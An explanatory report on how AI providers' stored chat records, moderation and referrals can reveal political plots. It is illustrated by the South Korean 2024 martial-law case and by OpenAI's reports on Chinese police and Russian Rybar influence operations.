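# AI Providers' Usage Records as a Source of Intelligence on Political Plotting

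## What a hosted AI service records and who can read it

Most people use AI models through a hosted service, in which the model runs on servers that a company, the provider, owns or rents, and users send it requests over a network. The provider keeps usage records, which include users' prompts, the model's answers, uploaded files, times, and account, payment and network details. OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) all keep such records. Some of the records may come from people engaged in political plotting, meaning secret planning to take or keep power unlawfully, to manipulate politics covertly, or to use violence for political ends. Anyone who can read these users' exchanges with the model may learn of the plot, sometimes before the plotters act.

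Plotters can be in office or out of it. Army officers may plan a coup against a government. A president may plan a self-coup, an unlawful seizure of further power by a leader already in office, for instance by suspending parliament under a pretext. Governments and opposition groups both run influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to shape opinion by hiding who is speaking. Political violence can come from a lone attacker or from a state that sends agents after its critics. Whether the plotter holds office matters a great deal, because a warning would normally go to the police or the intelligence services, which incumbents usually command.

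### From the keyboard to the server

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to tidy up a speech. Encryption protects the text as it crosses the internet, but OpenAI's servers decrypt it on arrival because the model needs plain text to produce an answer. According to OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company also receives the user's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), the date and time, and the type of browser and device, and it works out a rough location. It already holds the name, contact details, date of birth and login credentials the user gave on signing up, as well as payment data and transaction history for paying customers. The company records the speech as content, along with any files, images, audio or video the user attaches.

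Providers now collect much that the user never typed. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), the Gemini phone app gives Google call and message logs, contacts, a list of installed apps and the content of the screen, depending on the permissions the user has granted. A memory feature uses past chats to personalise later answers, and Google says it also holds chat summaries and "personalized insights". These could be quicker for an investigator to read than the chats themselves.

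AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by operating other software, leave a record of actions as well as words. When Google's agent uses a remote browser, Google collects screen captures, page content and the cookies that keep the user logged in to websites. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes new wording on multi-step tasks and connected apps, in force for consumer accounts since 8 July 2026. The fuller text, reproduced by the comparison site ConductAtlas, treats whatever Claude retrieves from a connected service as part of the user's inputs. So if one member of a group connects a mailbox, Anthropic's records can include messages from the other members, even if none of them has ever opened an account. Anthropic may also ask users to confirm their age or identity, and may then collect an image of an identity document or a facial template.

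All this concerns consumer accounts. A company or public body that buys access signs its own agreement with the provider, which governs what happens to its prompts. OpenAI also allows the administrators of a business account to open its members' content, so a ministry with such an account could read what an official wrote while using it to plot. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic normally deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days for customers who build Claude into their own software. It makes exceptions for policy enforcement, legal duties, and contracts of zero data retention, under which a provider does not store a customer's prompts and answers after responding.

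Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run the model on a machine they control. No provider then receives the requests, and the user holds any record of them.

### How long the records last

OpenAI publishes its retention periods for consumers in *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic in *How long do you store my data?*, and Google in its privacy notice.

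| Provider | Ordinary saved chat | Chat that filters or staff have picked out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Longer if OpenAI has banned the content or the account; no fixed limit |
| Anthropic | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years for the text, up to 7 years for the safety scores |
| Google | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Up to 3 years if a human reviewer has read it |

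OpenAI keeps temporary chats, which do not appear in the user's history, for up to 30 days, and Google keeps them for up to 72 hours. A document saved to a ChatGPT account's library remains after the user deletes the conversation in which it appeared. A legal duty can override any of these periods, as OpenAI explained to customers when a court ordered it to preserve data.

Some of the longer retention periods are less useful to an investigator than they look. Google detaches reviewed chats from the account before it sends them to outside reviewers, so the words may survive without the writer's name. Anthropic can keep its safety scores five years longer than the text. Once the text is gone, the company could establish that its filters had flagged an account but could not reread what the person wrote. Providers also keep material longest when they have already flagged it. If the filters missed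 a plot and its author later cleared the history, an investigator who arrives two months afterwards may find nothing on the server.

### How providers review what users write

Most conversations are never read by a person, because review begins with software. This is chiefly classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as "threat" or "spam". OpenAI also uses reasoning models, blocklists, hash-matching (comparing uploaded files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal ones), and reports from users and outsiders, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude that run during the conversation, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). The classifiers can trigger extra instructions that steer the model's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it from answering.

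When the software flags something, a person may look at it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes this stage most fully. Trained reviewers read the flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and the account's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, find a breach of the rules, or pass it up for closer review. The mildest response is a warning or a blocked answer. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes this as typical, with bans for egregious behaviour. A small number of cases are investigated further. Staff rate the overall risk in these cases against structured criteria and may consult mental-health and behavioural experts. If they find an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

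That sequence works for a single dangerous user but rather badly for an influence operation, where each request may be for a harmless-looking social media post. Anthropic therefore also uses what it calls hierarchical summarisation, in which software condenses individual interactions into summaries, then analyses the summaries together for signs of trouble at the account level. Its threat-intelligence staff compare unusual spikes in activity with normal use and check what they find against outside material such as industry reporting and hacker forums.

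According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Users appealed 398,000 of those bans and won about a tenth of the appeals. The total covers every kind of breach, including use from countries that Anthropic does not serve, so it does not show how much political plotting the company sees. It does give some idea of how many other breaches a plot would have to stand out from.

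### A conversation as evidence of intent

A phone company's record of a call normally consists of two phone numbers, a time and a duration. It is good evidence of who is in touch with whom, but not of why. A search query contains only a few words, which can leave the searcher's purpose unclear. For example, someone who looks up the constitutional rules on a state of emergency may be planning one or afraid of one.

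Chatbot users tend to express the same interest over a series of messages, and they explain what the answer is for because the explanation gets them better help. An aide might ask for a draft emergency decree, complain that the wording leaves the constitutional court an opening, ask for a stricter version, and then ask how many days the judges would need to respond. A search engine's log might hold the first and last requests as separate queries, but it would lack the complaint and the request for a stricter version, which reveal the aide's purpose. The chatbot's record also includes the model's answers, so a later reader can establish what the aide had learned by a given date.

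OpenAI says of its own moderation that a message that seems harmless alone can look more worrying as part of a pattern within a long conversation or across several. The company published no figures with that claim, and it was writing about detecting danger, which requires less evidence than proving intent in court.

Caution is warranted because people also ask chatbots about violence and coups for novels, for coursework, or because the news has upset them. A thriller writer could produce much the same text as the aide. OpenAI concedes that its automated systems may pick up signals without fully capturing intent, and that a user who does mean harm may never mention the target, the means or the timing. A chat also usually involves only one person, so unless that person names the others or connects a mailbox, a list of phone calls may be a better guide to who else is involved.

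### How a record becomes intelligence

A provider can investigate suspicious activity on its own initiative. Its staff trace the pattern, ban the accounts and sometimes publish a threat-intelligence report, which anyone can read, including the plotters. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and uncovered a much larger operation around the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel. The institute's website carried falsely attributed copies of academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. OpenAI banned the accounts, which originated in Russia, and judged that the campaign had reached only small audiences.

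A provider can also make a referral, reporting a user to the authorities without being ordered to. OpenAI made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, though Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, noted that the company gave no baseline for comparison. OpenAI's published threshold for referral is imminent and credible harm, but its privacy policy allows much more. The company may share data with governments if it decides, in its "sole discretion", that a user has broken the law or merely the company's terms. Anthropic likewise reserves the right to disclose data if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm or to address illegal activity. The limits on referral therefore depend largely on company practice, which can change.

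Authorities can also legally compel a provider to hand over records. Under its policy for American government requests, OpenAI (2026) requires at least a subpoena for non-content data, such as account details, and a search warrant or its equivalent for what a user wrote. It received 146 content requests and 620 non-content requests from governments in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Each request must identify the account and the period. Authorities therefore need a suspect before they can ask, so compulsion works well for confirming a suspicion but poorly for finding new suspects.

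A state has standing access when the law or a technical connection gives it continuing access to a provider's records, without a separate demand for each user. Officials can then search for people they did not already know about, and no one at the company has to decide whether a given search is justified.

Police who seize a phone or laptop can bypass the provider. *Conversational AI forensics* (Cho, Park and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for collecting the traces that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Claude leave in the different environments where people use them. Seizure is also the obvious way to get the records of a model run locally. Police generally need a suspect before they can seize a device, so seizure tends to come after an arrest, when the plot has already failed or succeeded.

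### The conditions for advance warning

A provider's record can warn of a plot only if the plotter uses a hosted service for something related to the plan and the provider keeps the record. Someone then has to recognise what it means in time, and the information has to reach a person who is able and willing to act on it.

Providers can recognize a plot most easily when it involves open violence, because they designed their classifiers and referral rules with violence in mind. The aide with the emergency decree makes no explicit threats. A reviewer abroad who doesn't know the politics of the aide's country could take the exchange for ordinary government work, and might see cause for alarm only on the night the decree takes effect.

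The last condition depends on who is plotting. If army officers are planning a coup, a provider that notices can alert the government, which has a strong reason to respond. If the head of government is the plotter, the police who receive the referral may answer to the suspect. The procedure OpenAI describes ends with a referral to law enforcement and has no separate step for that case. A provider could turn to a court, a parliament or the press, but it would have to decide which to trust, probably within hours and with only a chat log as evidence. A government with standing access to the records could also use them to look for its opponents, including those planning nothing unlawful.

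## South Korea, December 2024: a presidential guard's questions to ChatGPT

At about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, the country's parliament. Enough lawmakers reached the chamber to vote against martial law shortly after 1 a.m., and at about 4:30 a.m. Yoon announced that he would lift it. A court later sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection, and his appeal was still pending in July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Supreme Court upholds 7-year prison term for ex-President Yoon* (2026).

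Lee Kwang-woo headed the bodyguard division of the Presidential Security Service. Investigators said he had asked ChatGPT about "martial law", "declaration of martial law" and "dissolution of the National Assembly" at 8:30 p.m., two hours before Yoon declared martial law. Gizmodo's *Investigators Say South Korean President's Bodyguard Asked ChatGPT About 'Martial Law'* gives this account, relying partly on the South Korean daily Hankyoreh. If the time is right, Lee probably knew or guessed what was coming. That would put him closer to the plan than much of the cabinet, since Yoon had left nine ministers out of the meeting meant to review it.

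Lee's lawyer did not deny that Lee had asked the questions. He said that the investigators had the forensics wrong and that Lee did so after the declaration, when many South Koreans must have been looking up the same things.

Gizmodo first describes the questions as the three phrases, then as a question about what would happen if Yoon declared martial law. The second version would be much stronger evidence of foreknowledge, because it names the president and treats the declaration as a future event. Someone who had just seen the declaration on the news could have entered the three phrases alone.

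### How investigators came to have the questions

Gizmodo's account gives no indication that OpenAI noticed the exchange or warned anyone. Investigators found it in digital records while examining how the security service had shielded Yoon from arrest, and the lawyer's complaint was about forensics. Both details suggest that the investigators were working from a seized device or a copy of its data. Asia Business Daily reported in *Police Secure Secret Phones of Security Chief and Security Headquarters Director* that police had obtained encrypted phones belonging to Lee and to the service's deputy chief, Kim Seong-hun, but it is unclear which device held the ChatGPT questions. Cho and colleagues found that a hosted service can leave traces on the user's device. *LangurTrace* (Jeong, Lee and Park, 2025) examines the traces that locally run models can leave.

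The investigation concerned events in January 2025. Before the second attempt to arrest Yoon, Lee told his team to fetch two submachine guns and 80 rounds of ammunition and run out with them if investigators broke through the second gate, according to The Korea Times (2025). The officers did not act on the order.

On 21 March 2025 a judge refused to have Lee and Kim detained before trial. The judge found the charges open to dispute and saw too little risk that the two men would flee or destroy evidence, according to the legal newspaper 한국법률일보. Gizmodo reported that the court had dismissed some of the charges, but they went ahead. In July 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Lee to two and a half years for obstructing the arrest (Choi, 2026, *'Blocking the Arrest of Yoon Suk-yeol' Presidential Security Service executives*). The case then went to appeal, where the court cut the sentence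 of the service's former chief, Park Jong-joon, from four years to three (최, 2026, *항소심서 1년 감형…'윤 체포 방해' 박종준 전 경호처장, 징역 3년*).

Choi's lengthy account of the district court's reasons does not mention ChatGPT. The judges had to decide whether the defendants knowingly blocked a lawful warrant in January, which did not require deciding what Lee knew on 3 December. No court appears to have ruled publicly on when Lee asked his questions.

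### Two hours either way

The lawyer's objection is technically plausible. Computers usually store times in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is nine hours behind South Korean time, and software converts them to local time for display. If a forensic tool showed 8:30 p.m. on 3 December in UTC and an examiner took that for Korean time, Lee would actually have asked his questions at 5:30 a.m. on 4 December, an hour after Yoon backed down. This error would fit the defence's account, although Gizmodo does not report which error the lawyer alleged. Adding the nine hours twice would make the questions look later than they were, so that mistake could not help Lee.

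The device's clock can also be wrong. If it ran two hours slow, a question asked at 10:30 would be recorded at 8:30. Phones normally set their clocks from the network, so an error that large would be surprising on a phone, but less so on a computer whose owner had set the time by hand. An examiner can check by comparing the device's clock with the correct time and by looking for events with an independently known time, such as an incoming text message. An examiner could also read the wrong timestamp. Software may store one time for the start of a conversation and another for each message, so if Lee had opened a chat about something else at 8:30 and returned to it after the declaration, a careless examiner could date the later questions to 8:30.

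OpenAI's own copy could probably have shown whether the questions came before or after Yoon's declaration at about 1:30 p.m. UTC, because the server time for each message would not depend on the settings of Lee's phone. The copy would also give the exact wording of the questions, and so show whether they were about Yoon or only about martial law in general, but it would not prove that Lee typed them.

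Neither side is publicly known to have obtained that copy, and it may no longer have existed by the time they needed it. If Lee had deleted the conversation that night and OpenAI's current 30-day limit applied, the copy would have been gone by early January 2025, well before the argument over the forensics became public.

Timed evidence strongly influenced the ruling in another martial-law case. Former prime minister Han Duck-soo told the court that he had opposed the declaration. According to Financial News (2026), the judges reviewed security-camera footage from the presidential office, timed to the minute and second, and rejected his account.

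### Records the security service could delete

Senior South Korean officials also used secure phones, which are government handsets for encrypted calls. The Presidential Security Service, which guarded the plot's main suspect, ran the phones' server and therefore held important evidence about the plot.

Three days after the declaration, Park approved a "remote logout" that wiped data from the secure phones of Yoon, Hong Jang-won (a deputy head of the National Intelligence Service) and Kim Bong-sik (then Seoul's police chief). Park said in his defence that Hong had shown a call log in the National Assembly and exposed Yoon's secure-phone ID to the media. He said he had ordered routine security measures without knowing they would delete call records, according to Jung (2026), in *"Secure Phone Remote Logout" Park Jong-joon Says It Was "Exposed"*.

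The trial court acquitted Park, finding no clear intent to destroy evidence. *계엄 사흘 뒤 '비화폰 정보 삭제' 박종준 전 경호처장, 항소심 징역 1년* (최, 2026) reports that the Seoul High Court reversed the acquittal on 14 October 2026 and sentenced him to a year in prison. The appeal judges held that the phone data counted as evidence and that Park had accepted its destruction when he approved the deletion, according to Seoul Shinmun's *'尹 비화폰 삭제' 박종준 전 경호처장, 2심 징역 1년…무죄 뒤집혀* (2026).

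Police had already tried to reach the server on 17 December 2024, when they went to search the presidential office. The security service kept them out until they left at about 6 p.m., according to Asia Business Daily's *Police Withdraw After Over 7 Hours Standoff with Presidential Security Service*. The service eventually handed the server over voluntarily, and by May 2025 police had found traces of the remote deletions on it, according to Financial News' *'Martial Law State Council' CCTV Secured... Han Deok-su and Choi Sang-mok Banned* (2025).

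Prosecutors separately charged Kim Seong-hun with ordering the deletion of three military commanders' call logs at Yoon's direction. Kim denied giving such an order and told Asia Business Daily and other reporters that the system erased its data every two days anyway. He received a five-year sentence in the same July 2026 judgment as Lee. The Supreme Court upheld Yoon's seven-year sentence that day, which covers a conviction for restricting access to a former commander's call records.

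Park and Kim had no comparable power over OpenAI's servers. The security service could not wipe a ChatGPT account from its control room or turn police away from a data centre abroad, though Lee, or anyone holding his unlocked phone, could have deleted his chats. A government therefore has a harder time destroying a foreign provider's copy than its own records, at least while the account holder does not delete the chats.

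### Preparations that began long before

Lee asked his questions at the very end of the plot, whichever time is correct. Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon Suk-yeol Discusses 'Emergency Martial Law' Nine Times with Kim Yong-hyun* reports that Kim, the former defence minister, drafted the declaration, an address to the nation and a martial-law proclamation between 25 November and 1 December. The nine discussions in the title began in March 2024.

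Later investigators dated the start of the preparations even earlier. In December 2025 the special counsel Cho Eun-suk concluded that Yoon had been preparing for martial law since October 2023 at the latest (Yoon, 2025, *South Korean ex-president Yoon Suk Yeol began preparations for martial law*). Cho also said that Yoon and his associates had run abnormal military operations in October 2024 to provoke North Korea into giving them a pretext. Cho based the 2023 date partly on a notebook in which Roh Sang-won, a former military intelligence chief, kept a memo on commanders' appointments that matched the October 2023 reshuffle. A second special prosecutor's team has since found signs that the military's counterintelligence command was preparing from the first half of 2024 (Financial News, 2026, *Special Prosecutor Team Says DCC Has Been Preparing for Martial Law*).

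The early dates remain in dispute. At the appeal, Shin Won-sik, Yoon's former national security chief and a key witness, corrected his testimony about Yoon's earlier mention of an "emergency measure", calling it a "subjective association", according to Financial News. The written drafts from late November are stronger evidence, and even they predate Lee's questions by at least two days.

The planners discussed these preparations in person, and one of them wrote in a notebook. None of the evidence for the preparations came from an AI model.

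### Could the questions have given warning?

If the investigators' time is correct, OpenAI had two hours to notice three questions about public law that contained no threat and named no target. Nothing reported about the exchange comes near OpenAI's current threshold for a referral.

Even a better detector would mostly flag innocent people, because plotters are so rare. Suppose a service has 1.2 billion weekly users, 1,000 of whom are really plotting to seize power. Its monitor catches 90% of the plotters and wrongly flags only 1 in 10,000 of everybody else, which would be an impressive error rate for judging intent from text. The monitor would flag 900 plotters and about 120,000 innocent people, so only about 0.7% of its flags would be right.

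This is the base-rate problem. When the target is rare enough, even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. Reviewing a week's flags at ten minutes each would take about 20,000 hours, or some 500 people working full time, and they would have to reach Lee's chat before 10:30. The monitor would have to cut its false-alarm rate to about 1 in 1.3 million for half its flags to be correct.

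More information can greatly change the result. The monitor might recheck the people already flagged, keeping 90% of the plotters and wrongly keeping only 1 in 100 of the innocent people. Or it might watch only 10,000 senior officials and officers in one country, 20 of whom are plotting. The figures below are invented, and all assume that the first stage catches 90% of plotters.

| Hypothetical search | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
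|---|---|---|---|
| All 1.2 billion users | 900 | 120,000 | 0.7% |
| All users, with the second check | 810 | 1,200 | 40% |
| 10,000 officials, 1 in 10,000 wrongly flagged | 18 | 1 | 95% |
| 10,000 officials, 1 in 100 wrongly flagged | 18 | 100 | 15% |

The second check works this well only if it draws on new information, such as suspicious activity by linked accounts, because a second reader of the same chat would tend to make the same mistakes as the first. The last row is probably more realistic than the one above it, since officials have ordinary reasons to ask about emergency powers and would set off more false alarms than the general public.

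In Lee's case, the most useful fact beyond the questions themselves was his job. A question about dissolving the National Assembly is much more significant from the head of the president's bodyguards than from a law student. OpenAI might have held his name and payment details without knowing his occupation. The timing mattered nearly as much, because the same question became unremarkable once Yoon had declared martial law. A provider could match accounts against a list of officials, but it would then be monitoring public servants by name.

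A correct warning would also have had to reach the right people. If OpenAI had called the South Korean police that evening, it would have alerted a force led by Jo Ji-ho, with Kim Bong-sik in charge of Seoul. In February 2026 a court sentenced Jo to 12 years and Kim to 10 for their part in the insurrection, Financial News reported. The National Assembly could have used the two hours much better, since its members had to get into the chamber and vote.

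## OpenAI's February 2026 report: a Chinese police account and a Russian influence network

Nothing suggests that OpenAI noticed Lee Kwang-woo's questions about martial law, but the company does look for influence operations, hacking and scams among its users. It has published threat-intelligence reports on them since February 2024. By October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

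OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), released on 25 February, covers seven cases, four of them influence operations. One involved a user linked to Chinese law enforcement, and another supplied posts to the Russian network Rybar. A third defended an alleged Russian cult leader whom police had arrested in Argentina. In the fourth, a user probably based in Russia wrote articles for African news sites, many of which appeared under the name of an academic who does not seem to exist.

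### How OpenAI describes and rates a case

The report divides each case into four parts. "Actor" covers who was probably behind the accounts and where they were. "Behavior" covers what they did on ChatGPT and elsewhere, "Completions" covers what they used the model to produce, and "Impact" covers whether any of it worked. To assess impact, OpenAI relies heavily on public posts and news sites, because its own servers hold only what the operators typed and the model's responses.

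OpenAI rates an operation's impact on a six-step scale that Ben Nimmo, now the company's principal investigator, published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. *The Breakout Scale* ranks operations by how far they spread from where they began, because researchers can observe that spread while an operation is still running.

| Category | How far the operation has spread | Example from OpenAI's 2026 reports |
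|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Chinese comments on American data centres and tariffs |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | – |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | The Rybar network |
| 4 | Mainstream media repeat it | The campaign for the alleged cult leader |
| 5 | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people repeat it | A Russian front group in Latin America |
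| 6 | It causes a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | – |

A campaign can receive a high rating without reaching a large audience. The Argentine campaign's Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions, while Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The Argentine campaign still ranks higher because regional news outlets appear to have published some of its articles.

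The scale is also poorly suited to harassment, because a threat sent privately to one dissident can succeed without anyone else seeing it. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes the related criticism that the scale suits operations that try to go viral better than those that don't need wide exposure. OpenAI did not rate the Chinese police case. Its *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* argued that anyone still measuring China's operations by likes and retweets was missing the point.

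### The plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user asked for help with a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a politician who has since become Japan's first female prime minister. Takaichi had publicly criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. OpenAI links the account to "an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement" but does not explain how it made the link.

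The user proposed six tactics. Operators would post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi. They would criticise her stance on immigration, posing as foreign residents to email complaints to Japanese politicians. They would also stir up anger over the cost of living, accuse her of far-right leanings, turn attention from China to American tariffs, and post cheerful comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

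ChatGPT refused to help, and the user stopped for a while. At the end of October the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The status report followed the earlier plan except on Inner Mongolia, and it claimed that the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support.

The user mainly used the service to edit documents like this one. The status reports described what their author called "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. According to one, the user's province had 300 operators. Others referred to equivalent teams elsewhere, so OpenAI estimates at least hundreds of staff. They ran thousands of accounts, many of them fake, on Chinese networks and more than 300 foreign platforms. The user mentioned over 100 tactics in all. The teams also used AI for monitoring,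 profiling and translation, mostly open-weight models that they ran locally, including China's DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5.

Some of the tactics took place offline. According to the user, operators had disguised themselves as American immigration officials to warn a dissident, apparently in the United States, that their public statements had broken the law. Operators had also forged documents from an American county court to get a social media platform to take something down, but had not followed through. In China, plain-clothes officers had put up hostile posters near the homes of one critic's relatives, photographed the posters, and circulated the pictures as if someone else had put them up.

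Nimmo told reporters that the case had "revealed a lot" about China's strategy for covert influence and repression abroad, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). His assessment seems fair, provided the status reports were true.

### Which of the claims OpenAI could check

People who write status reports for their superiors have a reason to exaggerate, so OpenAI searched the public internet for traces of what the user had described.

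The best match was a Japanese hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", which the status report listed among those the operators had launched. OpenAI found that it had appeared in a small number of posts on X, Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv from late October, alongside memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right links and American tariffs. Hardly anyone had used the hashtag, so an outsider was unlikely to know of it. In November a more idiomatic version appeared with the same memes, so the operators had probably noticed that their Japanese sounded unnatural. Ten months before posting the original hashtag, one X account had insulted two of the user's other stated targets, the dissident Li Ying (known as Teacher Li) and the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders.

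Other matches are weaker evidence because they concern events that were already public, so an officer could have read about them and claimed the credit. The user described spreading a false report that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, with an obituary and photographs of a gravestone. Voice of America's Chinese service had covered that hoax in October 2023. The user also described a website that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents. Its name matched the logo of a site OpenAI had exposed in May 2024.

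OpenAI could only partly corroborate the user's claims about the dissident Hui Bo. The user claimed that operators had provoked Hui into arguments on X, filed thousands of complaints about the replies, and created dozens of lookalike accounts. When OpenAI looked on 29 November 2025, X had restricted Hui's account and a search for the name brought up impostors. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had filed the complaints.

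Very few people seem to have seen the campaign against Takaichi. No video on the YouTube channel OpenAI found had more than four views, the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108, and the posts on X typically had no engagement at all. The user reported in one update that the platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. In another, the user reported that the unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments. These figures are easier to believe than the user's boasts because they are unflattering to the user.

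The user also claimed that some dissidents had posted less or stopped entirely. OpenAI warned against taking this lightly, and view counts don't show whether someone is frightened. Li's and Hui's accounts were still active at the end of November.

Only OpenAI can read the status reports, although anyone can repeat the search for the hashtag. The company did not name the user or the province and published little of the original text, so readers cannot check the figure of 300 operators. It also has an interest in the subject, since it presents its products as "democratic AI" and competes with the Chinese companies whose models the police were said to be running. In 2023 the US Department of Justice accused Chinese police officers of much the same conduct, using fake accounts to harass dissidents abroad, which gives the general picture some outside support.

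Outsiders could more easily check the International Burke Institute, the supposed expert community that OpenAI exposed in August 2026. Its website listed at least three current or former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. None of them had heard of the institute, according to the Council's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. That confirmed the institute was deceptive, but the link to Russia still rested largely on OpenAI's account of where its users were.

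### Rybar's posts and its plans for Africa

Rybar, which The Record describes as a pro-war Russian military blog, has a network of accounts on Telegram and X. OpenAI banned a set of ChatGPT accounts used mostly to write and translate posts for the network. Some of the posts appeared under Rybar's name and others on accounts with no declared connection to it.

On one occasion the main user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most popular tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers, so the wording probably had little to do with the size of the audience. People on X would have seen six apparently separate accounts making similar points, but OpenAI could show that the tweets had a common source because it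 held the original batch.

The same user also sought ChatGPT's help with larger plans. The user asked it to translate into English a list of services that Rybar could offer to unnamed clients, including running social media accounts, a bilingual "investigative journalism" website about Africa, and paid articles in French-language media. The user also asked for edits to a proposal for what looked like an election-interference team, apparently in Africa, which would build a network of local agents and organise large events. Other prompts concerned an information campaign in the Democratic Republic of Congo and how elections work in Burundi and Cameroon. A set of options for Madagascar included inflaming protests. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year.

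OpenAI does not say whether ChatGPT edited the election proposal or refused. It found no activity in Africa that matched the pitches and no sign that mainstream media had picked up the network's posts. It rated the operation at the top of Category 3 on the Breakout Scale, based on how widely the posts had spread across social media. The scale cannot score plans, so the election proposal did not affect the rating, although it was much more serious than the posts.

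### What a plan in a prompt proves

A prompt shows that someone using the account had a particular text at a particular time, but not who wrote it, since users often paste in other people's work, or whether anyone approved it, paid for it or carried it out. In another of the February cases, accounts probably based in China had ChatGPT draft emails offering paid consulting work to American state officials and policy analysts. OpenAI could not determine whether the users had sent them.

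Rybar's documents are especially hard to judge because some of them were sales material. The $600,000 budget in one proposal may be what a client was ready to pay, or only what the seller hoped a client would pay. Some of the services listed did exist, since the same user was already supplying posts to accounts with large followings, but there is no similar evidence for the network of local agents.

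The evidence on the Takaichi campaign is much stronger. OpenAI had the plan, then a status report that closely followed it, then public posts with the hashtag from that report. If the user had never come back, OpenAI would have had only a refused request and no hashtag to search for.

The lack of activity in Africa probably doesn't mean very much. A search of public sources can find Facebook pages and Telegram channels, but it could easily miss an organiser who pays people in cash to attend a rally. The project might also have been planned for later.

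Protests in Madagascar led to a military takeover in October 2025, but OpenAI does not say when the user wrote the prompt about inflaming protests there. A prompt written before the protests began would deserve close attention from anyone investigating the takeover, while one written afterwards might be only a sales idea taken from the news. OpenAI has published nothing that connects Rybar to the takeover. An intelligence service with sources in the country could investigate further than a company can from its usage records.

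### Why the paperwork gives so much away

OpenAI learned about hundreds of Chinese operators from one account because the user's job was apparently to write up other people's work. An operator who posts insults all day knows only a few targets, while the person who compiles the monthly report has figures for the whole province. That person also has good reason to use a chatbot, since chatbots are good at tidying long documents, and must paste in the whole text to have it edited. A staffing summary contains little that a classifier would flag as dangerous.

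Other cases in OpenAI's February report include similar material. In the Argentine campaign, a user in Pakistan asked ChatGPT to help carry out instructions for running the operation, which required each fake account to post 20 times a day. The user writing for African news sites pasted in detailed feedback in Russian and attributed it to a manager. Some scam workers in Cambodia gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

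The clearest example came in October 2026, in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. A Russian operation had been spreading stories against Ukraine in Latin America, partly through the Social Research Center. The operators' internal reports discussed wage scales and whom to hire or fire. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026), this led OpenAI to conclude that the operators probably controlled the center and were not merely watching it or working for it. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the center's local employees apparently did research in good faith, unaware that they were working for Russians.

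This group used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see the operators making campaign content with its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Monitoring only for propaganda would therefore have missed most of what they did on the service. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level.

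Internal documents do not always identify the employer so well. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two Chinese campaigns. One blamed AI data centres for raising Americans' electricity bills. Its operators had ChatGPT edit work reports about building believable Facebook personas and keeping backup accounts. OpenAI judged that the operators probably belonged to a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. The other campaign attacked American tariffs and technology policy. One user called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a discussion. The prompts repeatedly contained the vocabulary of the public security system, but OpenAI could not work out which institution the users belonged to. It rated the activity Category 1, and most posts got little or no engagement.

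### After a refusal or a ban

ChatGPT's refusal delayed the Takaichi campaign by two weeks at most. OpenAI lost no information, because a prompt reaches the provider's servers even when the model refuses it. The user kept the account and continued to submit documents.

According to CyberScoop, the account regularly used ChatGPT to review and edit reports on the operations. The model refused to plan the harassment of a politician, but it seems to have given clerical help to an organisation that was harassing dissidents. Stricter refusals would have prevented this, but they might also have led the user to switch to one of the models that the teams were already running locally, and OpenAI would then have learned far less.

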